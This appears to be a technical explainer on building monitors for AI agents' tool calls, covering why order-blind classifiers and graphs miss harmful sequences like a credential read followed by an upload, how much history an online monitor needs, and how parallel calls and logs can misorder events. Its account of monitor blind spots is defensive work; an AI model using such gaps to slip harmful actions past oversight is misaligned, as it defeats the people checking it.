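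A classifier that uses pairs of neighbouring actions (n = 2) can still miss a harmful order. Suppose an agent lists a folder, reads a credential, lists the folder, uploads a file and lists the folder again. Swapping the read and the upload leaves the same four pairs: list–read, read–list, list–upload and upload–list. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish the two orders. With n = 3 it could, because only the harmful order contains the run read–list–upload. But if the agent listed the folder several times at each of the three points, a classifier with n = 3 would fail too.

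A graph of an agent's tool calls can lose their order. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a node and links join neighbouring calls. The links run in both directions so that the calculation can pass information both ways. As a result, any sequence of calls, such as read–send, has the same neighbour links as its exact reverse.

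Swapping calls in the middle of a longer session does change the links. In the deploy example, the trial run is next to the credential read in one order and next to the upload in the other. Short sessions are more vulnerable, because swapping the calls in a two-call session always reverses the whole session. One of Zavrak's datasets, ATBench, has a median of two to three calls per session.

Zavrak's graphs contain a second type of link, which joins two calls when text from the earlier call's output appears in the later call's arguments. These links also have no direction, but whether one exists can depend on the order of the calls. If a token appears in the output of a read and in the arguments of a message, the graph links the two calls only if the read comes first. A developer who removed these links to simplify the graph could therefore unknowingly remove the remaining evidence of order.

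### Where the proof stops applying

The proof requires the monitor to receive the same steps from both trajectories, differing only in order. In practice, changing the order often changes the contents of the steps. If an agent reads a key and then writes a message containing it, the key appears in the message's arguments. An agent that writes the message before reading the key usually can't include it. A monitor that receives the full contents of the steps without their order could therefore detect the leak from the message alone.

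The deploy example is harder because the arguments name a file without showing its contents, so the upload step looks the same in both orders. If the support site replied with the size of the file it had received, the two outputs would differ, and so would the bags. The monitor would still need a way to tell which size indicated harm. Recording the contents of the uploaded file would give it much better evidence.

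A monitor can distinguish trajectories only by the input it receives, even if the full record contains more. Two trajectories that differ only in their outputs look identical to a monitor that receives just tool names and arguments. Conversely, Wu and colleagues prove that evidence from outside the monitor's usual input can make perfect detection possible if it differs between the attack and the harmless case.

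Harmful and harmless sessions can also differ in content for reasons unrelated to the harm. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on weighted word counts from the full text of each session, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on synthetic data. They traced this score to how the data's creators had generated the sessions. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones.

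Xu found a similar flaw in an early version of the customer-data test. In 25 of 28 comparable cases, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, which gave the models an unintended clue. Two language models had judged the test sound. The proof provides a simple check for such clues. If a permutation-invariant monitor reliably scores above 0.5 on pairs that should differ only in order, it must be using a difference in their contents.

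If each item in the bag includes its step number, sorting the items by number recovers the whole sequence. The harmful trajectory then contains "4: read .env" and "5: upload session.log", while the harmless one contains "4: upload session.log" and "5: read .env", so the two bags are different. Timestamps and request numbers that increase with each call have the same effect.

A Deep Sets model can use these numbers. Let φ put the position of the credential read in one column and the position of the upload in another. The totals are (4, 5) for the harmful order and (5, 4) for the harmless one, so ρ can flag a session when the first number is smaller. If the agent reads credentials at steps 2 and 6, the first column adds up to 8, which is not the position of either read. The designer then needs more columns, for example one for each combination of action and position.

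Restoring the order raises the highest score a monitor could reach, but the monitor may still fall short of it. When Xu made the leaked values obvious, for example by giving a blood type as a delivery address, a 20-line program detected every leak, but the nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy. In a related comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

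The proof also depends on the monitor waiting until the session has ended. An online monitor judges the upload when the agent proposes it. The set of earlier actions at that point differs between the two orders, so the monitor can tell the two cases apart even if it stores those actions without their order.

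## Deciding how much history the monitor must keep

An online monitor can catch some harmful orderings with set memory, a record of which kinds of event have occurred so far, without their order or number. In the deploy example, the set contains "credential read" at the upload only if the agent read .env first.

### Rules that a set of past events can enforce

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, worked out exactly what a monitor with set memory can do. Fong starts from a general model of a monitor, the security automaton, which has four parts:

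- Σ, the possible events
- Q, the possible states, where a state is everything the monitor remembers
- q₀, the starting state
- δ, a function that gives the next state, δ(q, a), when event a occurs in state q

If δ has no value for a state and an event, the monitor blocks the event.

A shallow history automaton is a security automaton whose state is a finite set H of past events, with only one way to update it:

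δ(H, a) = H ∪ {a}, wherever δ has a value.

The builder therefore chooses only which events to permit after each set. To stop the leak in the deploy example, the builder leaves δ undefined for an external call whenever H contains a credential read.

Fong shows that a monitor can enforce four established security policies by remembering which actions occurred, without their order. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's confidential files may not open a competitor's, so the monitor needs only the set of files the consultant has opened. The low-water-mark policy gives every file and program a level of trustworthiness. A program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to that file's level and can no longer write to files above it. The order of the reads doesn't matter, because the program's level depends only on the least trustworthy file it has read. Similarly,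 a monitor for agents could block privileged actions once the agent has read untrusted text, such as an outsider's web page.

One-out-of-k authorization sorts programs into classes by what they do. For example, a browser may open network connections but not read the user's files, and an editor may read the files but not open connections. The monitor permits event a after history H if some class allows everything in H ∪ {a}. This condition doesn't depend on the order of events, so the policy would stop the deploy agent even when it uploaded the log first. The policy is therefore better suited to harms that come from a combination of actions than to harms that depend on their order.

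An assured pipeline makes data pass through steps in a fixed order, for example create, scan, redact and publish. Each step may run on a file only if the preceding step in the pipeline was the last one to run on it. The monitor only needs to keep the set of steps that have run on each file, because the pipeline never goes back. If the set is {create, scan}, those steps can have run in only one order.

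### Where set memory fails

A set of past events can't show whether a later event undid an earlier one. Suppose logging is on at the start and an agent runs three commands.

| Commands | Past events at the change | Count of each | Logging at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| enable, disable, change | {enable, disable} | 1 and 1 | off |
| disable, enable, change | {enable, disable} | 1 and 1 | on |

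In the first row, the enable command has no effect because logging is already on, though an agent might run it just to be safe. The disable command then turns logging off, so the change is not logged. In the second row, logging is turned back on before the change, so the change is logged. Both rows have the same past events in the same numbers, so a monitor that stores only which events occurred and how often must either miss the unlogged change or block the logged one. A monitor can tell the two cases apart by storing one bit that records whether logging is currently on.

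Fong proves the general limit with four events, a, b, c and d. The policy permits only the sequences abcd and badc and their beginnings. After two events, the set of past events is {a, b} in both sequences, so the monitor has to permit c next because of abcd and d next because of badc. It therefore also permits abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

Fong also describes a forgetful version, which can delete events from the set at each step. If every enable command deletes "disable", the set contains "disable" exactly when logging is off. Deleting events also helps when a pipeline returns to an earlier step, as when an agent edits a script, tests it and edits it again. A plain set contains "edit" and "test" both before and after the second edit, although only the earlier version of the script has passed the test. The forgetful version can keep only the latest step for each file.

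Some policies cannot be enforced with any forgetful set. With two kinds of event, there are only four possible sets but eight possible sequences of three events. At least two sequences must therefore leave the monitor with the same set, so it cannot enforce a policy that requires it to treat them differently.

Adding a time index to each event removes the limit, as Fong notes, just as step numbers restore the order of a bag of actions. But the set then gains a new entry at every step.

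### Five tests for a monitor's memory

Other kinds of memory keep more than a set, or keep something different. Five pairs of histories based on the two running examples help to compare them:

- Distant read: the agent reads a credential and sends data 40 steps later, or it sends the data first.
- Toggle: the agent runs enable, disable, change, or disable, enable, change.
- Spaced toggle: the commands are the same as in the toggle test, but with two file listings before, between and after the logging commands.
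- Repeated toggle: the agent runs disable, enable, enable, disable, change, or disable, enable, disable, enable, change.
- Two files: the agent copies a secret to a.txt, rewrites a.txt without the secret, copies the secret to b.txt and uploads a.txt. In the harmful order, it swaps the two copying steps, so a.txt contains the secret when the agent uploads it.

The table shows whether each memory differs between the two histories when the agent proposes the potentially harmful action. Every memory except the last stores kinds of event, such as "credential read" or "copy", without file names.

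| Memory | Distant read | Toggle | Spaced toggle | Repeated toggle | Two files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Set | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ordered pairs | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Last three actions, including the proposed one | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Every three-step window so far | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Finite-state machine | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
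| Machine that remembers file names | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each type of memory allows a monitor to answer certain questions about the past. Computer scientists describe such a question as a formal language, which is a set of sequences. Here, the set contains the histories after which the monitor should block the proposed action.

### Counts and sets

A language is commutative if reordering a sequence never changes whether it belongs to the language. The histories that contain a credential read form a commutative language, but the histories that end with logging off do not. A monitor can decide membership in any commutative language by counting how many times each event occurred. If it keeps only the set of events that occurred, it can decide membership only when that depends solely on which events are in the set.

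Takata and Seki (2009), in *Comparison of the Expressive Power of Language-Based Access Control Models*, give a rule that a monitor can't enforce if it keeps only the set of functions called so far. Under this rule, a program may call h only after it has called g an odd number of times. The set is {g} after the first call to g and stays {g} after any further calls to g. The same problem might arise on a server if a single command toggled logging on and off. The monitor could work out the logging state from a count of those commands, but a single bit that flips with each one would take less memory.

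If an agent has 50 tools, the monitor needs 50 bits to record which ones the agent has used. Recording how many times the agent has used each tool takes about 500 bits for sessions of up to 1,000 steps. A builder who only wants to link credential reads to later sends can keep a single bit that records whether the agent has read a credential.

BPFence, a monitor that runs inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), uses bits of this kind. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes flags that start as false and become true when a certain event happens. One test policy blocks a process from making a network connection after it has read a sensitive file. Galletta ran one program that imitated the attack and another that did similar but legitimate work, and BPFence stopped only the first. This suggests the rule works as written, but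 a test of two programs can't show how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

In Galletta's measurements, each extra flag added about 19 nanoseconds to a file operation that took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor. A web server under heavy load handled 5.5% fewer requests with two policies active. The monitor's delay is far shorter than the time a language model takes to write a tool call, so it should rarely matter for agents.

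False alarms are a more serious problem. BPFence never resets a flag while the monitored process is running. If a monitor did the same for an agent that read a token in its first minute and then worked all day, it would block every later external call.

The builder also has to decide which processes' history a flag describes. BPFence can keep separate flags for each process or for each container, an isolated group of processes. An agent's shell tool may start a new process for every command, so one process reads .env and another uploads the log. BPFence passes flags from a process to the processes it starts, but neither of these processes started the other. A flag for the whole container would cover both.

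*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a system that records what a program may still do rather than what has happened. Each piece of code has a fixed set of rights, and whenever it runs, the program loses any current rights that the code lacks. If a trusted library calls an unknown function that has no right to delete files, the library can't delete a file afterwards unless it explicitly restores the right. The current rights can fit in a short row of bits.

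A monitor could use this approach to remove an agent's right to change permissions after the agent reads an outsider's text. But Takata and Seki point out that completing a call never adds to the current rights, so the approach can't express a rule in which one call, such as an approval, permits a later one. A set of events can express such a rule because it can include "approval received".

### Ordered subsequences

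A subsequence is some of the events in a history, in their original order, with any number of other events between them. A monitor can detect a chosen subsequence by linking flags so that each can become true only after the previous one.

Galletta uses linked flags against an attacker who reads an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines), connects to another machine, and runs a command there. The flag for the connection becomes true only if the flag for the key is already true. If the process connects first and reads the key later, the connection flag stays false.

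Linked flags also pass the toggle test. One flag records that an enable command has happened, and a second records that a disable command came after it. The second flag is true after "enable, disable" and false after "disable, enable", no matter how many other calls come between the two commands.

These flags cannot distinguish the two histories of the repeated toggle, because both contain every possible pair of commands (disable before enable, enable before disable, two disables and two enables). Tracking subsequences of three commands would distinguish these two histories, but any fixed length would fail with enough repetitions.

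A language is piecewise testable if whether a sequence belongs to it depends only on which subsequences, up to some fixed length, the sequence contains. With 50 tools, there are 2,500 ordered pairs, but a builder who already knows which orderings are harmful needs flags only for those.

### Fixed windows

A window is a run of consecutive actions. A monitor whose window holds the last three actions, including the proposed one, can detect whether a change came immediately after a disable command. If two other actions come between the command and the change, the command is no longer in the window.

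With 50 tools, there are 50³ = 125,000 possible three-step windows, but none of them can contain both a credential read and a send 40 steps later. That takes a 41-step window. Storing the last 41 tool names takes only about 250 bits, but there are 50⁴¹ possible 41-step windows. A builder could not list the harmful ones individually, and a detector trained on whole windows would see almost none of the possible windows.

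A monitor could instead store every three-step window that has occurred so far. It would still have a record of the credential read when the agent proposed the send, but it would need up to 125,000 bits to record what a single flag can. It would also fail the spaced toggle. The file listings separate the logging commands so widely that no window contains both, so the two histories contain exactly the same windows.

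The languages that a monitor can recognise with this larger memory are called locally testable. Whether a sequence belongs to such a language depends only on which windows of some fixed length occur in it and on its first and last few items. *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints* (Tawbi, Debbabi and Talhi, 2008) connects locally testable properties with security monitors that keep a bounded history. Windows work best when the harmful steps must be close together, for example when a tool requires one call to follow another immediately.

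### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The credential example needs two states, "no credential read" and "credential read", and the machine can link the read to a send 40 or 4,000 steps later. Another two-state machine can track whether logging is on, moving to "off" after a disable command and to "on" after an enable command. It passes all three toggle tests because only the latest command affects its state.

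A regular language is one that a finite-state machine can recognise. It is also star-free if recognising it doesn't require counting in cycles, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. If the agent uses separate commands to enable and disable logging, the histories that leave logging off form a star-free language. If a single command flips the setting, those histories form a regular language that is not star-free.

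A monitor with set memory over a fixed list of event kinds is also a finite-state machine, with one state for each possible set. But the number of sets doubles with each kind added to the list, so 50 kinds give about 10¹⁵ states. A machine designed for one harmful ordering usually needs only a few states.

*Concordat* (2026) applies this idea to agents by making each tool available only in certain states. In its airline example, the agent must describe a change to a reservation and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. After the change, a state machine can return to the state in which the agent needs a new "yes". A monitor that kept only a set of past events would still have the old "yes", so it could treat a single approval as permission for every later change.

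A rule can also require an action to happen later. *Security Policies as Membranes in Systems for Global Computing* gives a policy in which every lock must be followed by an unlock:

(Σ₁* (lock Σᵤ* unlock)*)*

Here Σ₁ means any action except lock, Σᵤ means any action except lock and unlock, and the star means zero or more repetitions. The same pattern could require an agent to turn logging back on after turning it off. An online monitor can block a second lock immediately, but it can't report a missing unlock until the session ends or a deadline passes, because the agent could still unlock before then.

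Finite-state machines can fail when tasks can nest to unlimited depth. Java's stack inspection, for example, is a security check that examines the rights of every unfinished call. Takata and Seki prove that no finite-state machine can reproduce this check for every program. An agent that delegates work to a second agent, which delegates to a third, could create the same problem. The builder can avoid it by limiting the depth of delegation.

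### Machines that remember values

In the two-files test, both histories contain the same kinds of events in the same order: copy, rewrite, copy, upload. Only the file names differ, so a finite-state machine that ignores names can't tell the histories apart. A monitor can do so by keeping a list of files that contain the secret. It adds a file when the agent copies the secret into it, removes the file when the agent rewrites it, and checks the list before each upload.

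*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, includes a rule of this kind. It forbids uploading a file that was copied from a protected file and has not been rewritten since. *Sapien* (2026), another policy engine, stores people and amounts. In its example, the agent must list recent transactions before it can send money. The recipient must be a sender in that list, and the amount must also appear there.

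Set memory would fail the two-files test even if it included file names, because at the upload the set contains the same two copies and the same rewrite in both orders. The monitor has to store the names and also remove each one when its file becomes safe.

The list grows with the number of files, so the monitor needs either unlimited storage or a way to handle a full list. BPFence stores values for rules with deadlines in fixed-size tables and discards the least recently used entry when a table is full. If a monitor did this with its list of secret files, an agent that handled many other files could push an important name off the list. Blocking uploads when the list is full would be safer, but it would also stop harmless ones.

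### Choosing the least memory that works

For each harmful ordering, the builder should write out the harmful history and its harmless counterpart, ending both just before the action that the monitor should block. The builder should then find a question about the past whose answer differs between the two histories, such as "Has the agent read a credential?" or "Is logging on?" The monitor needs to store the answer and anything required to keep it up to date.

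Fong gives a condition for checking that a memory can be kept up to date. If α(w) is what the monitor remembers after history w, then for any two histories w and w′ and any next event a,

if α(w) = α(w′), then α(wa) = α(w′a).

If the monitor stores the same information after two histories, it must also store the same information after the same event is added to both. Suppose it stores only whether the second-to-last action was a credential read. It then stores "no" after both "list, read" and "list, list". If the agent next lists another folder, the answer should become "yes" for the first history and stay "no" for the second. The monitor can't make this update from its single bit, so it must also store whether the last action was a credential read.

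If nothing later can undo an event, the monitor needs only a flag that never resets. If a later event can undo it, the monitor needs a bit that can change back. If whether the event is in effect can differ between files, the monitor needs a separate bit for each file name. These rules give the following minimum for the six families of harmful orderings.

| Family | Question for the monitor to answer | Least memory |
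|---|---|---|
| Secret and send | Has the agent read a secret? | one flag |
| Safeguard and change | Is the safeguard on? | one bit for each safeguard |
| Check and use | Has this file changed since its last check? | one bit for each file |
| Action and approval | Has someone approved this action, and has the agent already used the approval? | a list of unused approvals |
| Deletion and backup | Does a backup of the current version exist? | one bit for each folder |
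| Untrusted text and privileged action | Has the agent read an outsider's text? | one flag |

If the flag in the first row causes too many false alarms, a list of file names is more precise, provided the monitor can follow the secret from file to file. But the list would miss a secret that the agent read and then typed into a message.

The builder can test each choice by putting unrelated calls between the important steps, repeating commands that undo each other, and using more than one file. If a harmful history and a harmless one ever produce the same memory, the memory needs to store more. The monitor can keep several small memories side by side, so one difficult rule does not require a larger memory for the others.

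The monitor's stored state can also be wrong. If logging was already off when the session began, a bit that starts as "on" is wrong until the agent next changes the setting. Another administrator could turn logging off, and the agent's trajectory would not show it. Where possible, the monitor should check the server's logging setting at the start of the session and before an important change.

Failed commands need similar care. Fong's set records events that the monitor has permitted, and in Galletta's SSH example, an attempted connection sets the flag. Counting a failed credential read as successful can cause a false alarm. Counting a failed command to enable logging as successful is more dangerous, because the monitor would treat logging as on while it was off. The monitor should mark a safeguard as restored only after the tool's output or a direct check confirms it.

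A monitor can't answer some questions just by remembering which events occurred. *Sapien* gives the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A flag can record that the agent read the document before writing the email, but the monitor needs the text of both to judge the summary.

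## Recording the order and setting aside the order that does not matter

A monitor must record an agent's actions in the order they took effect. If the recorded order is different, the monitor's memory will be wrong no matter how carefully its builder chose what to store.

### Four times for one action

For each action, a log could record when the agent proposes it, when the software around the agent starts it, when it takes effect, and when the tool returns its output. The effect usually comes before the output, but a tool that queues an email may return its output before the email goes out.

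If an agent makes one call at a time and every tool finishes its work before returning, all four times give the same order. With parallel calls, the four orders can differ. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that, by default, recent Claude models can propose several calls in one turn. The developer decides whether to run them at the same time or one after another.

Suppose the deploy agent proposes two calls in one turn, first to upload session.log and then to read .env. The transcript, the text record of the agent's calls and their outputs, lists the two calls in the harmless order. But the software runs both at once, and the upload tool takes a second to connect before it copies the file.

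| Event | Seconds after the proposal |
|---|---|
| Upload starts | 0.01 |
| Read of .env starts | 0.02 |
| Read of .env returns the token | 0.05 |
| Software saves the token in session.log | 0.06 |
| Upload tool copies session.log | 1.20 |
| Upload completes | 1.90 |

The token leaves the machine even though the upload was proposed and started first. Sorting by completion time gives the correct order here, but it can also make the monitor raise a false alarm. If the upload tool copied the file immediately and then took two seconds to send it, the upload would be harmless but would still finish last.

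Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, demonstrated this fault in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. LangGraph's tool runner starts all the calls in a turn at once, then lists the results in the order the model wrote the calls. Khan asked three models to set up a database in five steps, the last of which directs live traffic to it. The models put several calls together in 33 turns. In 24 of those turns, the calls took effect out of order, and the software could direct traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. The transcript showed the intended order in all 33 turns.

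The models' calls and LangGraph's code were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays, so 24 in 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The models also differed in how often they grouped their calls. GPT-4o mini did so in all 30 trials, Llama 3.2 in three of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none of 60 turns.

When Khan made the software wait for each call to finish before starting the next, none of the 33 groups ran out of order. This takes longer because the delays add up. *Tool Executors*, from the documentation of another agent framework, Strands Agents, recommends running tools sequentially when one depends on another's side effect. Waiting doesn't help with a tool that returns before its effect happens, such as the one that queues an email.

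Parallel calls can also cause an online monitor to miss a harmful sequence. *Sapien* checks a call when the agent proposes it and records the call after it completes. If the surrounding software checked a whole group of calls before running any of them, a monitor that works this way would check the upload before recording the credential read, even if the agent had listed the read first. The monitor should therefore check each call as if any other call in the group could take effect first, or the software should check and run the calls one at a time.

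Agents that share data can interfere with one another even if each makes only one call at a time. In an example Khan constructed, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th. In tests of scenarios based on public example code, Khan found this type of error in 89 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with shared data, and in none of the 500 sessions without it.

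### Happens-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that does not rely on clocks. The definition covers any system of processes that exchange messages, where each process goes through its own events one at a time. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in three cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
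- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
- a → c and c → b for some other event c.

The notation a → b means that event a could have affected event b. Two events are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a, meaning that neither could have affected the other.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) adapt the relation to agents in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their monitor, FORGE, orders each message before everything its recipient does after reading it, each tool call before its result, and each result before any later event that uses it. They argue that a monitor should consider what may have influenced an action, which is often only part of what came earlier in the log.

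Suppose one agent reads a credential at 10:00 and another uploads a report at 10:05. If nothing passed between the two agents, the events are concurrent and the report cannot contain the credential, even though a log sorted by time lists the read before the upload.

This conclusion is safe only if the record includes every channel between the agents. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the phone call. An unrecorded shared file causes the same problem for agents. In the parallel version of the deploy example, the token reaches the upload through session.log, so a record that omits reads and writes of that file contains no link between the two calls.

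Clocks can sometimes establish the order when the record contains no link. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, treats a recorded time t as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the largest likely clock error. Event A came before event B for certain only if

t_A + ε_A < t_B − ε_B.

If two servers' clocks are each accurate to within 50 milliseconds, we can tell which of two events, one recorded on each server, happened first only if their timestamps differ by more than 100 milliseconds.

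Clock errors can also make a proper action look improper. If the approval server's clock runs fast, a payment that waited for approval may appear in the log before the approval. Recording the approval's identifier with the payment can prevent this confusion.

Lamport also describes logical clocks, which are counters that don't rely on real time. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. The recipient then moves its own counter past that value. If a → b, then a has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not prove that one event influenced another. For example, two agents that never communicate can have events numbered 3 and 5 that are concurrent.

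### What to log

The following fields let a monitor reconstruct most of the order.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Session identifier | groups the calls that belong to one task |
| Call identifier | matches each output to its call |
| Parent identifier | links a call to the agent or call that started it |
| Position in the turn | preserves the order in which the agent proposed parallel calls |
| Start and end times, and the machine that measured them | show which calls may have overlapped |
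| Versions of files read and written | show which of two overlapping calls reached a file first |
| Approval identifier | links an action to the approval it relied on |

Builders can get several of these fields from existing standards. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. In its *Tracing API*, each operation has its own identifier and another that links it to related operations. OpenTracing, an earlier standard, gives each operation a start time, a finish time and references to the operations that caused it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends OpenTelemetry to agents.

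If a builder invents a private format, other tools may not be able to read it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the website software project Drupal, describes such a case. Drupal's AI modules recorded the links between calls as prefixes in text labels, so every dashboard had to decode the prefixes itself. A later change added a prefix that no existing dashboard could read.

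The log should distinguish what the agent proposed from what the software ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit logs, has separate fields for the proposed call, any human approval, the command that ran and its outcome. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's record also identifies the event that requested the work. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of auditing agents before they act, includes the events of all helper agents in the main trajectory. Otherwise, the monitor would not see that a helper had read a credential.

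*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes sending all events through one gateway, which numbers them and adds to each record a hash of the previous record (a short code computed from its text, which changes if the text does). The hashes make it harder to rearrange the log secretly, but if events reach the gateway in the wrong order, it will number them in that order.

Logs from other systems can arrive too late for an online monitor. CloudTrail, for example, records activity in accounts at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, records arrive about five minutes after a call on average, but this time is not guaranteed. *Understanding CloudTrail events* adds that events in these files appear in no specific order. A post hoc monitor can wait and sort the events by time, but an online monitor needs to get them directly from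 the software that runs the tools.

### Independent actions

A correct record still contains a lot of order that makes no difference. An agent may list a folder and then read deploy.sh, or do the two in reverse, and a monitor should treat both cases alike. The happens-before relation doesn't remove this order, because when a single agent works step by step, the relation puts all of its steps in sequence.

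As in the swap test, two neighbouring actions are independent if they can trade places without changing what either returns or the resulting state. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, a 2025 paper on checking programs as they run, gives the standard formal version. The independence relation I is a set of pairs of actions. It is symmetric, and no action is independent of itself. Any pair outside I is dependent.

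Two trajectories are equivalent if repeated swaps of neighbouring independent actions turn one into the other. In symbols, for any earlier steps x and later steps y,

x a b y ≡ x b a y whenever (a, b) is in I.

A trajectory together with everything equivalent to it forms a Mazurkiewicz trace, named after the computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz.

### The 720 orders of six actions

The six steps of the deploy example have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, all of which can run with fixed arguments. How many classes these orders fall into depends on which differences the builder counts.

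| Difference that counts | Dependent pairs | Classes | Orders in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 720 |
| whether the uploaded log contains the token | credential read and upload | 2 | 360 |
| which outputs the uploaded log contains | upload and each other step | 32 | 12 to 120 |
| the exact sequence of lines in session.log | every pair | 720 | 1 |

A literal reading of the definition of independence gives the last row, because the software saves each output as it arrives and any swap therefore changes the order of lines in session.log. Ignoring their order leaves 32 classes, since each of the other five steps can come before or after the upload (2⁵ = 32).

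For the credential leak, only the order of the credential read and the upload matters. Swapping these two steps pairs each harmful order with exactly one harmless order, so 360 of the 720 orders are harmful. A good monitor flags every order in which the read comes before the upload and none of the others.

A bag-of-actions monitor corresponds to the first row because it treats every pair of actions as independent. A detector that memorised whole trajectories would correspond to the last row, and would have to learn 720 separate classifications to represent one fact about two steps.

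### A standard form and a graph

The builder can get one verdict per class by converting each trajectory to a standard form before the monitor reads it. *Generating Representative Executions* (2017), a paper on testing programs without repeating equivalent runs, describes two such forms.

The lexicographic form is the member of the class that comes first in alphabetical order. It is built by repeatedly taking the alphabetically first remaining action that doesn't depend on an earlier remaining one. The Foata form arranges the actions in layers, placing each in the first layer that comes after all the earlier actions it depends on.

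| Form | Credential read before upload | Upload before credential read |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | list, message, read .env, read deploy.sh, run, upload | list, message, read deploy.sh, run, upload, read .env |
| Foata, layer 1 | everything except the upload | everything except the read of .env |
| Foata, layer 2 | upload | read .env |

All 360 harmful orders reduce to the first column and all 360 harmless ones to the second. But the lexicographic form puts the message "I have uploaded the log" before the upload in both columns. A language model reading that form might conclude that the agent lied to the user, so the model should also receive the original record.

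A graph contains the same information without putting the steps in a new sequence. It has one node for each step and an arrow from the earlier to the later step of every dependent pair. Two trajectories with the same steps are equivalent exactly when their graphs match. In the deploy example, the graph has six nodes and one arrow between the credential read and the upload, pointing to whichever came later.

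Suppose the builder also wants to know whether the agent claimed to have uploaded the log before uploading it. The upload and the message are then dependent too, which makes four classes.

| Order of the three steps | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| read, upload, message | 120 |
| read and message in either order, then upload | 240 |
| upload, then read and message in either order | 240 |
| message, upload, read | 120 |

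The token leaks in the first two classes, so a monitor for leaks should give them the same verdict.

The graph also reduces how much history a monitor has to read. To judge a proposed upload, the monitor can follow the arrows backwards and ignore every step it doesn't reach. FORGE uses a similar graph, in which an arrow means that one event may have influenced another.

Ordering rules can also account for independence. Sapien has a "shuffle" operator for subtasks that don't affect each other. If one subtask is to read the inbox and then send an email, and the other is to search the web and then post a message, there are six ways to order the four calls while keeping each subtask's steps in sequence. The operator allows all six, whereas a rule that prescribed one fixed sequence would reject five.

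### How to establish independence

Builders can compare what each action reads and writes. If R(a) is the set of things that action a reads and W(a) the set of things it writes, then a and b are independent when

W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) = ∅ and W(b) ∩ R(a) = ∅.

In words, neither action writes anything that the other reads or writes.

The formula can give the wrong result if the lists are incomplete. According to their descriptions, one tool in the deploy example reads .env, and the other reads session.log and writes to the support site. These lists have nothing in common, so the formula wrongly classifies the calls as independent. The lists omit the software's own write to session.log after every call. Anthropic's advice that independent, read-only operations are usually safe to run in parallel could mislead a developer here, because the call that reads .env looks read-only.

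If the builder adds that write to every call, every pair of calls becomes dependent because they all write to session.log. The builder can avoid this by listing "the token in session.log" as a separate item that the credential read writes and the upload reads. Only those two calls are then dependent, which gives the two classes of 360.

The formula can also mark two calls as dependent when their order doesn't matter. For example, it does this when two calls each add a different name to an unordered contact list, because both write to the list. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (2023) notes the same limit for concurrent programs, where Mazurkiewicz equivalence allows only correct reorderings but misses some of them.

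The swap test can check the lists by running the calls in a sandbox, but the result may depend on the starting state. Swapping "enable logging" with a change to a setting makes no difference if logging is already on, but if it is off, the order determines whether the log records the change. *Generating Representative Executions* handles such cases with a dependence relation that varies with what has run so far. A builder who wants one fixed list should test several starting states and mark the pair as dependent if swapping the calls makes a difference in any of them.

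Some effects occur outside the sandbox and require expert judgement. For example, when a customer stops a CloudTrail log, AWS still shows the past 90 days of account activity in its console. An agent that stops the log and then changes a setting may therefore leave a record of the change. That record makes the order harmless only if someone will check the console in time.

Experts should be able to say that they don't know. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a method for labelling agents' records, lets the annotator abstain and stores the evidence behind each label. Doing the same for a list of independent pairs would let a later reviewer see which entries came from a test and which from an opinion.

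### The two possible errors

If the builder wrongly marks the credential read and the upload as independent, all 720 orders fall into one class and have the same standard form. A monitor that reads only this form can't distinguish the leak from the harmless case. The untrusted-text family is especially prone to this error because its pairs usually pass the swap test.

Wrongly marking actions as dependent splits the data into too many classes. Suppose the builder wrongly marks two more pairs as dependent: the folder listing and the read of deploy.sh, and the trial run and the message. The two classes of 360 become eight classes of 90. A trained detector then has, on average, a quarter as many examples of each class, and it may learn an accidental pattern, such as that attackers list folders first. Language models can also be sensitive to irrelevant order. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*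 (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) found this in DeepSeek-R1 by reordering independent facts in science problems.

When in doubt, the builder should treat two actions as dependent if either could contribute to a harm. An unnecessary alert gives someone a chance to correct the list, whereas a missed leak may give no sign that the list is wrong. The builder should also keep the original trajectories, because the standard form doesn't preserve the order of pairs marked as independent.

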